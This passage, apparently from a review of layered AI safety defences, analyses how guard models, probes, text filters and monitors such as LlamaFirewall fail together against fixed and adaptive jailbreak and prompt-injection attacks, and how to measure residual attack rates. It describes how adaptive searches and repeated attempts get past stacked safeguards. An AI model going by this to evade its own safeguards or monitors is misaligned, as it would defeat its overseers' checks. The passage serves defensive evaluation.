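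The results for averaged scores, described earlier, are more direct evidence that the probe catches attacks the text classifier misses. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's worked better than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers. The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, so the better combination didn't gain its advantage by blocking more of them. They chose the averaging weights on the same attacks they reported results for, which makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are. This probably matters little for the probe, since equal weights worked almost as well.

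### Two layers around an agent

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few published tests of two layers separately and together. The layers, both part of Meta's open-source system of the same name, differ in size and method. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that checks what the agent reads for typical jailbreak phrases. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model, here Llama 4 Maverick, to judge from a record of the agent's reasoning and actions whether the agent is still working on the user's task.

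They tested both layers on recordings of ten language models doing 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. Each model did the tasks twice, once normally and once with an instruction planted in material the agent retrieves. The normal runs show how often the layers interrupt legitimate work. A flag from either layer counts as stopping the attack, so this is an any-block stack. The table includes the corrected product estimate, which accounts for attacks that fail even with no layer in place.

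| Layers running | Attack success rate | Share of otherwise successful attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.53% | 42.7% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 16.4% |
| Both, product estimate | 1.23% | 7.0% |
| Both, measured | 1.75% | 9.9% |

The measured rate is about 40% higher than the corrected product estimate. AlignmentCheck missed 16.4% of all attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but 23% of those that PromptGuard had missed, and the correlation between the two layers' misses is about 0.16. This is well below the correlations for most pairs of language models in the other studies, but those studies used different cases. Multiplying the two attack success rates without the correction gives 0.22%, an eighth of the measured rate.

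PromptGuard is much weaker than AlignmentCheck but still worth adding to it. The addition reduces the attack success rate from 2.89% to 1.75%, while the share of ordinary tasks that the agents complete falls only from 43.1% to 42.7%. AlignmentCheck alone lowers that share far more, from 47.7% with neither layer running to 43.1%.

All the attacks in this test follow one template, which Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge is narrow. The layers judged finished recordings, and a flag counted as a successful defence even if it came after the agent had carried out the planted instruction. The real residual attack rate could therefore be higher than 1.75% even for this one kind of attack.

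### Antivirus engines

*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examined the same question for antivirus engines. The researchers used 1,599 malicious files that a network of decoy computers had caught in 2008, and sent each one to 32 engines every day for up to 30 days. They excluded six engines that failed to detect the malware more than 10% of the time, so that weak engines would not exaggerate the benefit of combining several.

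None of the other 26 engines caught everything alone, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs did. The worst pair missed less than 1%, while the worst single engine missed between 1% and 10%. But at least one file got past 14 engines on the same day. One combination of ten engines missed at least 0.1% of its tests, far more than ten engines would miss if they failed independently.

These engines came from different companies, but they could learn about a new file from the same source. The researchers submitted the files through VirusTotal, a service that passes what it receives to all the antivirus companies. Many of the files may also have been slightly altered copies of the same program. The study tested only the part of each product that recognises known files, not the parts that watch how a program behaves.

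In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013) repeated the exercise with 922 newer files and 42 engines and again found that combining engines helped. They also counted how often an engine stopped detecting a file it had detected earlier. Comodo's engine did so for 139 files. A vendor may delete a detection rule because it flags harmless files, or merge several rules into one to save time, so a joint miss rate can rise after an update meant to improve a product.

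### Choosing the next layer

These tests suggest that a developer who already runs a language model as a layer would do better to add a competent layer of a different kind than another language model. Yang's data show this most clearly. With "review" counted as a miss, Haiku, Opus and Sonnet all missed the same 32 dangerous actions. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of these and the rule layer caught 28, even though GPT-5.5 alone had a lower miss rate (9.8%) than the rules alone (13.9%).

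A different mechanism isn't enough by itself. The blocklist of 50 patterns, which works much like the rule layer but misses 85.7% of dangerous actions, caught only 2 of the 32. The value of the full rule layer also depended on the kind of action. A stack of rules and one judge did significantly better than a stack of two judges in all 12 comparisons on the largest collection, but did better in only one of the 12 on the cloud actions.

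Yang tested a pack of rules for the cloud actions, developed without looking at this collection. The pack reduced the rule layer's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught no additional action that any set of three judges had missed. With "review" counted as a catch, it stopped 17 more of the cloud actions, and each of the four judges had already caught all 17.

On the cloud actions, the pack cut the rule layer's misses from 46 to 29, so the product estimate of shared misses for the rules and Sonnet fell from 1.6 actions to 1.0. Both layers still missed the same 3 actions, and the correlation between their misses rose from 0.18 to 0.27. The pack improved the rule layer only on actions easy for the judges. Yang warns against generalising from one pack, and another set of rules might do better, especially if its author started with the actions the judges missed.

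The evidence on mechanisms is limited. Yang compared only text patterns with general-purpose chat models, Anthropic's comparison does not include a joint miss rate, and LlamaFirewall's test used one type of attack. A developer can reasonably use mechanism to decide which layers to try first, then choose among them by running each on the attacks the current stack misses.

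## Attackers who adapt to the whole stack

A joint miss rate from a fixed attack set is an average over the attacks in that set. Two of Yang's 560 dangerous actions (0.4%) got past all five layers. An attacker who learns the wording of those two can write more like them, and the share that gets through then depends on the attacker instead of the set. Yang therefore warns developers not to treat near-independence as protection against an attack aimed at the actions that every layer misses.

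### From an average to a search

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word one harmful request. Layer A misses 100 of them, layer B misses 100, and both miss the same 10. A tester who picks wordings at random will find a joint miss rate of 1%. An attacker who keeps revising the request needs only one of the 10, and anyone who finds it has beaten the stack for that request. The two kinds of test therefore count different things:

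fixed attack set: residual attack rate = attacks that succeed ÷ attacks on the list

adaptive attacker: residual attack rate = requests for which the attacker finds a prompt that succeeds ÷ requests tried

The second rate depends on how long and how cleverly the attacker searches, so it has no single value for a given stack.

The stack's attack success rate also can't be worked out from tests of separate layers. If no wording got past both A and B, a persistent attacker could beat either layer alone every time but never both together. The attack success rate would be 100% against each layer and 0% against the stack. Two miss rates of 100% would force a joint miss rate of 100% only if both layers received the same fixed list of prompts.

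Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the effect of adaptation. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-7B for three kinds of attack: the plain harmful request, one prepared attack text reused for every request, and an automated search that revises its prompts in response to the layer it targets.

| Layer running | Plain request | Prepared attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% |
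| Filter for improbable text | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| Probe on a middle layer of the model | 3% | 29% | 73% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 3% | 5% | 65% |
| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The filter stops the prepared attack completely but hardly affects the adaptive one. The probe flags 89 of the 100 plain requests but none of the 300 prompts the search produced against it. A developer who tested either layer only on a fixed list could report a residual attack rate close to zero.

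Many published results have this weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, one at a time, with attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues list the LlamaFirewall paper among those that reuse a fixed set of known attacks, so the 1.75% success rate it reports for two layers together is an average over that set. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast for a complete pipeline. Conventional attacks never succeeded against it, but an attack designed for its layers succeeded 71% of the time.

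A fixed list of test prompts can overstate how well a layer works, even when attackers don't adapt. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate model classified 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts were in the training data. Testing on new prompts can expose this problem, but showing whether an attacker could work around the layer requires a search for attacks that succeed. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends doing both.

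### Three quantities

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers around two openly available models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Two layers look for unusual text, two are probes, and one is a guard model. The other two are a priming prompt, which is an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and a majority vote over altered copies of the user's prompt. Neither of these two blocks anything itself. They ran every search three times from different random starting points.

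They distinguish three quantities that people easily confuse when they talk about layers "failing together".

| Quantity | What the testers do | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| Requests vulnerable behind both layers | Attack each layer separately | Requests for which both attacks succeed, possibly with different prompts |
| Prompts missed by both layers | Send the same finished prompts to every layer | Prompts that succeed behind both layers |
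| Residual attack rate of the stack | Attack the assembled stack | Requests for which one prompt gets through everything |

The two-layer formula for φ fits only the second quantity, because only in that case do both layers receive the same input. A developer would want to quote the third. For all three quantities, the study records whether the attack obtained a harmful answer, so the model's own refusals count as failed attacks even when no layer flagged the prompt.

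### How much one attack agrees with itself

When the researchers attacked each layer separately on Vicuna, the attacks tended to succeed on the same requests. For the fifteen pairs of layers without the guard model, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65. Taken alone, those values look like strong evidence that the layers share weaknesses.

As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly against Vicuna with no layers and correlated the results. The three pairs of runs had φ values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. This correlation can therefore only come from the requests, the model, the search and the grading. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and the attack succeeds on mostly the same ones in every run.

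Five of the fifteen pairs had a correlation (φ) above the control value of 0.620, and ten had one below it. The largest, between the two probes, was 0.646, which is 0.026 above the control, but the three control values differ by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two layers' failures are more correlated than the results of two runs of the same attack without the layers. It also doesn't show that the layers fail independently, which would require a correlation near zero. Holding the difficulty of each request fixed lowered the average correlation for these pairs from 0.585 to 0.171.

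Pairs that include the guard model had much lower correlations, between 0.01 and 0.11, but this isn't good evidence of diversity. The guard let so few attacks through that its column of results is nearly all zeros, which leaves little variation to correlate.

The control needs several runs. After two runs, no pair exceeded the control average, but the third run lowered that average enough that five pairs did. On Llama-2 the three control values were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, so a researcher who stopped after the first run would have based a firm conclusion on a value more than twice either of the others.

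### The same prompts sent to every layer

To measure the second quantity, the researchers collected 800 finished prompts from all the searches against Vicuna and sent each one to every layer. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, the other text filter blocked 7, the other probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786.

Prompts transferred easily from one layer to another because most of the layers, being inactive, gave the search nothing to adapt to. With the guard excluded, prompts optimised against a particular layer succeeded behind it 71.7% of the time, and prompts optimised against something else succeeded behind it 69.5% of the time. These similar rates therefore don't suggest a shared weakness, though they normally would.

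On Llama-2, counting blocked prompts would have been misleading. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, or 64%, yet attack success was almost identical with and without it (φ = 0.965), because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. One of the text filters blocked only 295, but many of those would otherwise have succeeded. A developer needs the unprotected model's answers to the same prompts to tell these cases apart.

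### Attacking the assembled stack

The guard model blocks so much that it is hard to see what the other six layers contribute, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested those six without it. On Vicuna, a search against all six together succeeded for 57.3% of requests.

| Figure for the six-layer stack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate rates | 14% |
| Requests that were vulnerable behind all six, each attacked separately | 47.3% |
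| Assembled stack, attacked directly | 57.3% |
| Product corrected for the model's refusals | 64% |
| Best single layer | 64.7% |

The two products are calculated here from the study's separate rates, which run from 65% to 75%. The raw product, 14%, is a quarter of the true figure because it counts the model's refusals six times. Corrected with the 74% that succeed without any layer, it comes to 64%, which is too high. So the product can err in either direction, depending on whether the tester divides by all attacks or only by those that would otherwise succeed. (The same calculation gave 11% and 53% in an earlier example because those figures came from the 800 shared prompts.)

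The corrected product is close to the rate for the best single layer, the majority vote, because the other five layers let through nearly everything that would have succeeded. The assembled stack did somewhat better than either figure, possibly because finding one prompt that gets past all six layers is harder than finding a separate prompt for each.

The more natural way to combine separate tests is to count the requests that were vulnerable behind each of the six layers. This gave 47.3%, which was ten points too low. A developer who relied on it would have expected the stack to improve on its best layer by 17 points, but it improved by 7. The same count was also 7 to 9 points too low for all four pairs of layers that the researchers assembled and attacked. None of those pairs did better than its stronger layer alone.

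Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between layers, but some of the gap probably comes from luck in the searches. A request counts as vulnerable behind six layers only if six separate searches all succeed, while the assembled stack faces one search. The control runs indicate how large this effect can be. With a success rate of 74% and a φ of 0.62, two runs against the unprotected model would both succeed for only about 67% of requests, which is a gap of 7 points with no layers to interact. One of the four pairs, the two text filters, also had a gap of 7 points, although those filters blocked almost none of the adaptive prompts.

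Whatever the cause, the developer can't calculate the stack's rate from the separate tests. The result on Llama-2 was similar. The six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% calculated by overlapping the separate results. The best single layer let through 5.3%, so the other five layers added no measurable protection there.

Even when the assembled stack is attacked directly, the measured success rate depends on the search used, so it isn't a property of the stack alone. An earlier version of *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) reported an error in the opposite direction. Overlapping the separate results predicted a 19% success rate against the six-layer stack, but the search found no successful prompt for any of the 100 requests. The current version uses different thresholds and a corrected search, and it finds a successful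 prompt for more than half of the requests.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested stacks without adapting the attacks to them. They chose five attacks that worked well against models with no defensive layers, then tested combinations of layers against those attacks. Their three recommended combinations reduced attack success by 85% to 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Luo and Han acknowledge that this method may leave out attacks aimed at particular defences, so the reductions may not hold against an attacker who knows what the stack contains.

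Their tests also include four output guards that, unlike most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's layers, block a large share of attacks. On two older models, the guards left 33%, 29%, 84% and 33% of the original attack success when each was used alone. Multiplying those shares gives 2.7%, but the four together left 12.4%. The product is only approximate because the shares are averages over several attacks and two models, but a more than fourfold gap is hard to explain by averaging alone.

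### A second kind of attack

The attack succeeded for 2.3% of requests with all seven layers running on Vicuna, and for 3.0% with the guard model alone. The difference is two successes in 300 attempts, which is far too small to show that the other six layers helped.

That makes the stack depend almost entirely on the guard, so Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate tests with a second automated search that generates prompts differently. The second search succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first, but did worse against every other layer. It tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first, so the difference in budget can't explain its higher success rate against the guard. According to the researchers, the first search tends to produce prompts that look like jailbreak attempts, while the second produces prompts that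 the guard classifies as harmless.

| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard seems to have stopped very few of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the second search's attempts failed against it, but 78% failed with no guard at all. This comparison is slightly unfair to the guard, because searches against a layer ran longer than the search against the unprotected model. Searches against the two text filters ran equally long, and 24% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 19% against the guard.

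The 2.3% for the full stack comes from the first search. A stack that depends almost entirely on one layer will probably have a much higher residual attack rate against attacks that layer handles badly. A developer who had tested with the first search alone would also have chosen to rely on the guard, the only layer that let more attacks through in the second search than in the first. The correlations between layers changed too. The average φ in the control runs was 0.620 in the first search and 0.296 in the second, where again no pair clearly exceeded the control.

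The comparison with engineering redundancy doesn't hold when attackers adapt. The models of Eckhardt and Lee and their successors assume that inputs arrive in a fixed mixture, even if nobody knows what it is. An attacker can choose that mixture to exploit what the layers have in common.

### Layers that affect one another

The seven-layer stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. The prediction from testing each layer separately would be 60, the number of requests that the product refused with at least one layer running alone. The full stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no single layer caused the product to refuse. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals, the stack refused 398 (99.5%), compared with a predicted 90%.

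This result is possible because the priming prompt and the majority vote both change what the model receives. If every layer only blocked prompts, and gave the same verdict regardless of the others, the stack would refuse exactly the prompts that at least one layer refuses. For example, if a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, the model might answer when the priming prompt tells it to be careful, and also when a few characters are wrong. It might still refuse when it gets the cautious instruction and the garbled question together, which testing each layer alone wouldn't reveal.

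Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes read internal activity that the other layers have already altered. That may be part of the explanation, but in the order they describe, the probes come before the layers that change the model's answer.

Once a layer changes the text, the order of the layers matters too. Paraphrasing an attack before it reaches a classifier might remove a disguise and make the attack easier to recognise, or it might remove the odd phrasing that the classifier would have noticed. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven layers in a different order as a different system that needs its own test. In safety training, *Defenses at Odds* (2026) similarly found that reversing the order of two methods sometimes changed whether they were compatible.

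This also makes it hard to choose layers one stage at a time. Luo and Han picked the best options at each stage and then combined them, because testing every combination was impractical. They note that this method assumes the stages don't interact, and that two options that look poor separately might work well together.

Refusing harmless requests is a serious drawback of these defenses. Vicuna alone refused 8% of them, and adding the guard model raised that to 26%. The full stack refused 83% and provided no measurable extra protection over the guard model against the first search.

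### How the graders counted success

All these success rates depend on how answers are judged to be harmful or not. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model that took no part in the search. It judged each distinct answer five times, and they kept the majority verdict. Repeated judgements of the same answer disagreed 4.7% of the time.

The grader also returned a refusal instead of a verdict for 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where an attack had worked. Recording those 240 as harmless would have lowered the measured attack success rates by 7 to 9 points for most layers. The researchers instead had another company's model grade them, and it classified 167 as harmful.

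One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, concentrating on the difficult cases. The researcher judged 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 under the automated grading, so the published success rates may be somewhat low. Using the human labels raised the success rate for individual layers by up to 6 points and left no pair above the control. These checks support the large differences, such as that between 3% with the guard and 74% with no layer. They give less support to differences of a few points, especially since the only human labeller also worked on the study.

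Other audits have found that automated judges can both overcount and undercount successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and concluded that many attacks appear more successful than they are, because the judges mark harmless answers as harmful. Its human labellers saw only answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful, so they could catch that judge's false alarms but not the harmful answers it had missed. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that three general-purpose language models recognised between 6% and 65% of the answers that people had labelled as successful attacks. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), small graders put the share of harmful answers at 1.0% on a set where the comparison figure was 24.8%. Changing the grader could therefore change a stack's quoted rate more than adding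 a layer would.

### Older models and strong layers

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat date from 2023 and are far smaller than the models behind commercial products. The study uses one set of harmful requests and two kinds of search. Each attack is a single message, so the study doesn't cover an attacker who builds up a request over a long conversation. Its rates shouldn't be applied to a current commercial stack. The problems it identifies in combining separate tests don't depend on model size, but the size of the errors on a bigger system is unknown.

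The method also works worst on the stacks that developers most want to know about. Against Llama-2 with all seven layers, the search found no successful prompt in 300 attempts, which leaves no failures to compare. The stack also refused every harmless request, but Llama-2 refused half of them even without any layers. Before a full study, Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest attacking the model without any layers and sending it harmless requests, which takes little effort. If hardly any attacks succeed or hardly any harmless requests get an answer, the full test can't reveal much about how the layers combine. They describe measuring shared failures among effective layers as an open problem.

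## Small rates, few tests and repeated attempts

The better a stack works, the more attacks a tester has to send to measure how often it fails. A stack with a residual attack rate of 0.1% lets through one attack in 1,000 on average, and someone has to write, send and grade all of them. Multiplying the layers' miss rates is tempting because it can give a figure that small from a few hundred attacks.

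### What a test without failures supports

Suppose a stack stops every one of n attacks. If its true residual attack rate is p, and the result of one attack tells us nothing about the next, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 attacks, that chance is about 5%. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would make the result less likely than 5%, which leaves

95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

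If all 300 attacks in a test fail, the result therefore supports a claim of "below 1%". Claiming "below 0.1%" takes about 3,000 attacks with no successes. Some researchers use a two-sided interval, which has an upper limit of about 3.7/n. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded against two recent models working in a web browser, and gives an upper limit of 2.60%. The 3/n rule would give 2.1%.

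Headlines often omit the upper limit on the true rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. That is a strong result, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% in such scenarios.

*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) claims 100% blocking from even smaller tests. One configuration stopped all 100 attacks, but its residual attack rate could still be as high as 3%. Only 30 of those attacks had succeeded with the defence switched off, so the other 70 are weak evidence that the defence works. It stopped all 30, but with so few tests, it could still miss nearly 10% of attacks that would otherwise succeed.

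### Precision that comes from an assumption

If three layers each miss 30 of 300 attacks, each has a miss rate of 10%, and multiplying the rates gives 0.1%. Sampling error in the three rates gives this product a 95% interval of about 0.06% to 0.18%. A tester who directly counted the attacks that all three layers missed would need around 11,000 attacks to get an interval that narrow. The extra precision comes from assuming that the layers fail independently.

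The same 300 attacks are also a weak test of the independence assumption. If the layers miss independently, there is a 74% chance that no attack gets past all three. If the true joint miss rate is 0.5%, five times the product estimate, there is still a 22% chance that none does. A developer who finds no joint misses has therefore learned very little about which case applies.

Showing that the product is wrong takes far less data. In Yang's test, 2 of 560 dangerous actions got past all five layers, a joint miss rate of 0.36%. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.043% to 1.28%, or from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 78. It excludes any rate at which the chance of two or more misses, or of two or fewer, would be below 2.5%. Even the lower end is more than 100 times the product estimate of one in 280,000. The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for the fact that all the actions came from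 one project.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers who write flight-control software faced a much harder version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a requirement that a system fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy of a system that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years on average before failing.

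A combined system's failure rate can depend heavily on whether its parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that vote on each answer. Each version is wrong once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, two or more are wrong together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system's chance of failing in an hour is then about one in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

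Butler and Finelli also show how a long test can mislead. Suppose each of two versions fails about once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but suppose the true rate is once in ten million. A 100-year test would probably produce no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions are independent, although the system fails about 1,000 times as often as they think. They conclude that, for systems this reliable, an experiment can show that a model of joint failures is wrong but never that it is right.

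Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, a stack that has stopped 300 attacks without a miss has roughly an even chance of stopping the next 300. Anyone who claims much more than the test shows must have believed most of it beforehand. A developer who multiplies miss rates is relying on a prior belief that the classifiers fail independently.

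Experience with earlier projects can only weakly support such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's last three stacks all turned out nearly independent, the probability that the fourth will too is 80%, assuming the four are similar enough to compare.

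Developers of classifiers are in a better position than aircraft engineers because they can test for a miss rate as low as 0.1%. This takes 3,000 attacks, which software can send in an afternoon, though finding 3,000 that really differ from one another is much harder. No feasible test could confirm a joint miss rate of one in ten billion, which Dung and Mai calculated for ten independent techniques.

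### Many variants of a few attacks

Automated tools can produce thousands of successful attacks that rely on a handful of tricks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two tools that write prompt injections. One found 7,132 working attacks against a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies in new ways. At worst, the new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

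The researchers blame this at least partly on repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse that trick on the next task. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these compare wording. One tool's developers reported that it passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

The experiment was about training, but repetition causes a similar problem in testing. If a layer recognises one version of a trick, it will probably recognise most of the others, so the thirtieth version adds little evidence. Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If a test contains n prompts in groups of m variants, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a group, then

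effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Suppose a test uses 3,000 prompts, made up of 100 attacks with 30 variants each. If ρ is 0.5, the prompts count as about 194 independent tests, and a clean result supports "below 1.5%" instead of "below 0.1%". If all the variants of an attack always give the same result, the prompts count as 100 tests and support only "below 3%". When a stack stops everything, a tester can't estimate ρ because the results don't vary, so it is cautious to count only distinct attacks.

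*CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model built for cybersecurity, reports many more attacked episodes than distinct injections. It tests guarded agents on 32 tasks, each with the same two injections, for a total of 64 attacked episodes. A guard that looks for fixed text patterns let no attack succeed in any of them. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate should be below about 5%, but the guard had recognised only two injections, 32 times each. A third injection with different wording might get past it every time. For another system, which let 7 of 64 attacks succeed, the paper gives an interval of 3.1% to 20.3% and calls it "conditional". Adding more tasks would narrow such an interval but would not test the system against other injections.

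### One attempt and many attempts

The rates so far count attacks. Someone who wants a harmful answer can try more than once, and may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Butler and Finelli use the same formula to turn a failure rate per input into a failure rate per flight. At a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

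The same 1% rate can also occur when 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. Repeating one randomly picked request 100 times then has a 1% chance of success, the same as trying it once. Trying 100 different requests, picked at random, again gives a 63% chance of at least one success. A persistent attacker's chance of success therefore depends on how much each new attempt differs from the last, as well as on the rate per attempt.

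Resending the same prompt can work, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may answer a prompt it refused earlier. It doesn't help against an input classifier, which normally gives identical text the same score each time. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compared resending one prompt with trying different ones, using a small open model with no classifier. The model obeyed a planted instruction about half the time. The researchers estimate that an attacker who tries ten different prompts would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for one who sends the same prompt ten times. The attacker who resends is therefore 16 times as likely to fail on every attempt (6.4% compared with 0.4%).

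Results from published tests of larger models usually fall between the two extremes. The table compares measured success with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
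| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.7% | 200 | 17.5% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's test | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The first two rows come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports tests by the security company Gray Swan. The coding figures come from *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a community blog post on Coder Legion. The computer-use figures come from VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6. Schneier (2026) quotes the last two rows in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

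Over 10 or 15 attempts, assuming that attempts are independent is a fair approximation, though it always somewhat overestimates the success rate. Over 100 or 200 attempts the estimate is far too high, because some test cases take many more attempts to break than the average rate suggests. The three figures for Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's test fit a simple mixture almost exactly. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of cases and no chance on the other 37%, the success rate is 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100. Other mixtures might fit as well, and a longer test might break some of the remaining 37%.

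When cases differ in this way, the formula gives an upper limit, as long as the attacker doesn't improve with practice. Attackers who learn from each refusal can exceed that limit, because their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first.

### Safeguards against a persistent attacker

A layer that stops most single attempts may do much less against someone who keeps trying. VentureBeat also reports on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, where an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without extra safeguards and 2.09% with them, a 70% reduction. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once without the safeguards and an 88% chance with them. If every attempt on a given case had the same result, repeating an attempt would not help, and the safeguards would still stop 70% of the attackers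 who would otherwise succeed. We can't determine from the single-attempt rates which assumption is closer to the truth.

When attackers had 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in computer use, they succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of about a quarter. These percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have used as few as 14 scenarios, with attacks succeeding in three fewer when safeguards were on. Fourteen scenarios would be too few to show how much the safeguards help in general, but the 57.1% rate suggests that an attacker who kept trying had a good chance of getting through.

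Readers also have to check the number of attempts before comparing two published rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a chemical-weapons request at 1.4% in one attempt. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's prompt-injection rates within 15 attacks, which range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

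The 1.4% rate is per attempt and the 2.3% rate is within 15 attempts, so they can't be compared directly. A rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts could mean as little as 0.16% per attempt, and 1.4% per attempt could mean as much as 19% within 15. The two tests also measure different kinds of attack, so the rates would not be comparable even if they were converted to the same number of attempts.

### Attacks, people and messages

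A residual attack rate measured on one mix of attacks doesn't carry over to another, and test sets rarely match live traffic. Testers tend to collect elaborate attacks, while live traffic may contain many crude ones copied from the internet and a few from skilled people whose methods aren't in any test set.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a layered defence cut the attack success rate from 73.2% to 8.7%, and that most of the attacks that still succeeded were in its "advanced" category. A product that faced a larger share of advanced attacks would probably have a higher rate. If developers publish the rate for each category, readers can recalculate the total for their own mix of attacks.

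Reweighting doesn't correct for attacks that the test left out. The two models that resisted all 140 of Saban's browser attacks failed up to 100% of the time on a different benchmark, which plants malicious instructions in the skill files that coding agents use. The upper limit of 2.60% was correct for the browser attacks, but it doesn't measure the risk to coding agents.

A residual attack rate is also a share of attacks, not of messages or users. Suppose a product receives a million messages a day, 1,000 of them attacks, and 1% of the attacks succeed. The product then gives ten harmful answers a day, which is 0.001% of messages. If 10,000 of the million messages were attacks, the rate per message would be ten times higher, although the stack would be no worse.

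When each attack has a 1% chance of success, the number of people who succeed depends on how the attacks are divided among them. If 1,000 people send one attack each, about 10 of them succeed, or 1%. If 10 people send 100 attacks each and the attempts are independent, about 6 of them succeed at least once, or 63%. The product gives ten harmful answers on average in both cases.

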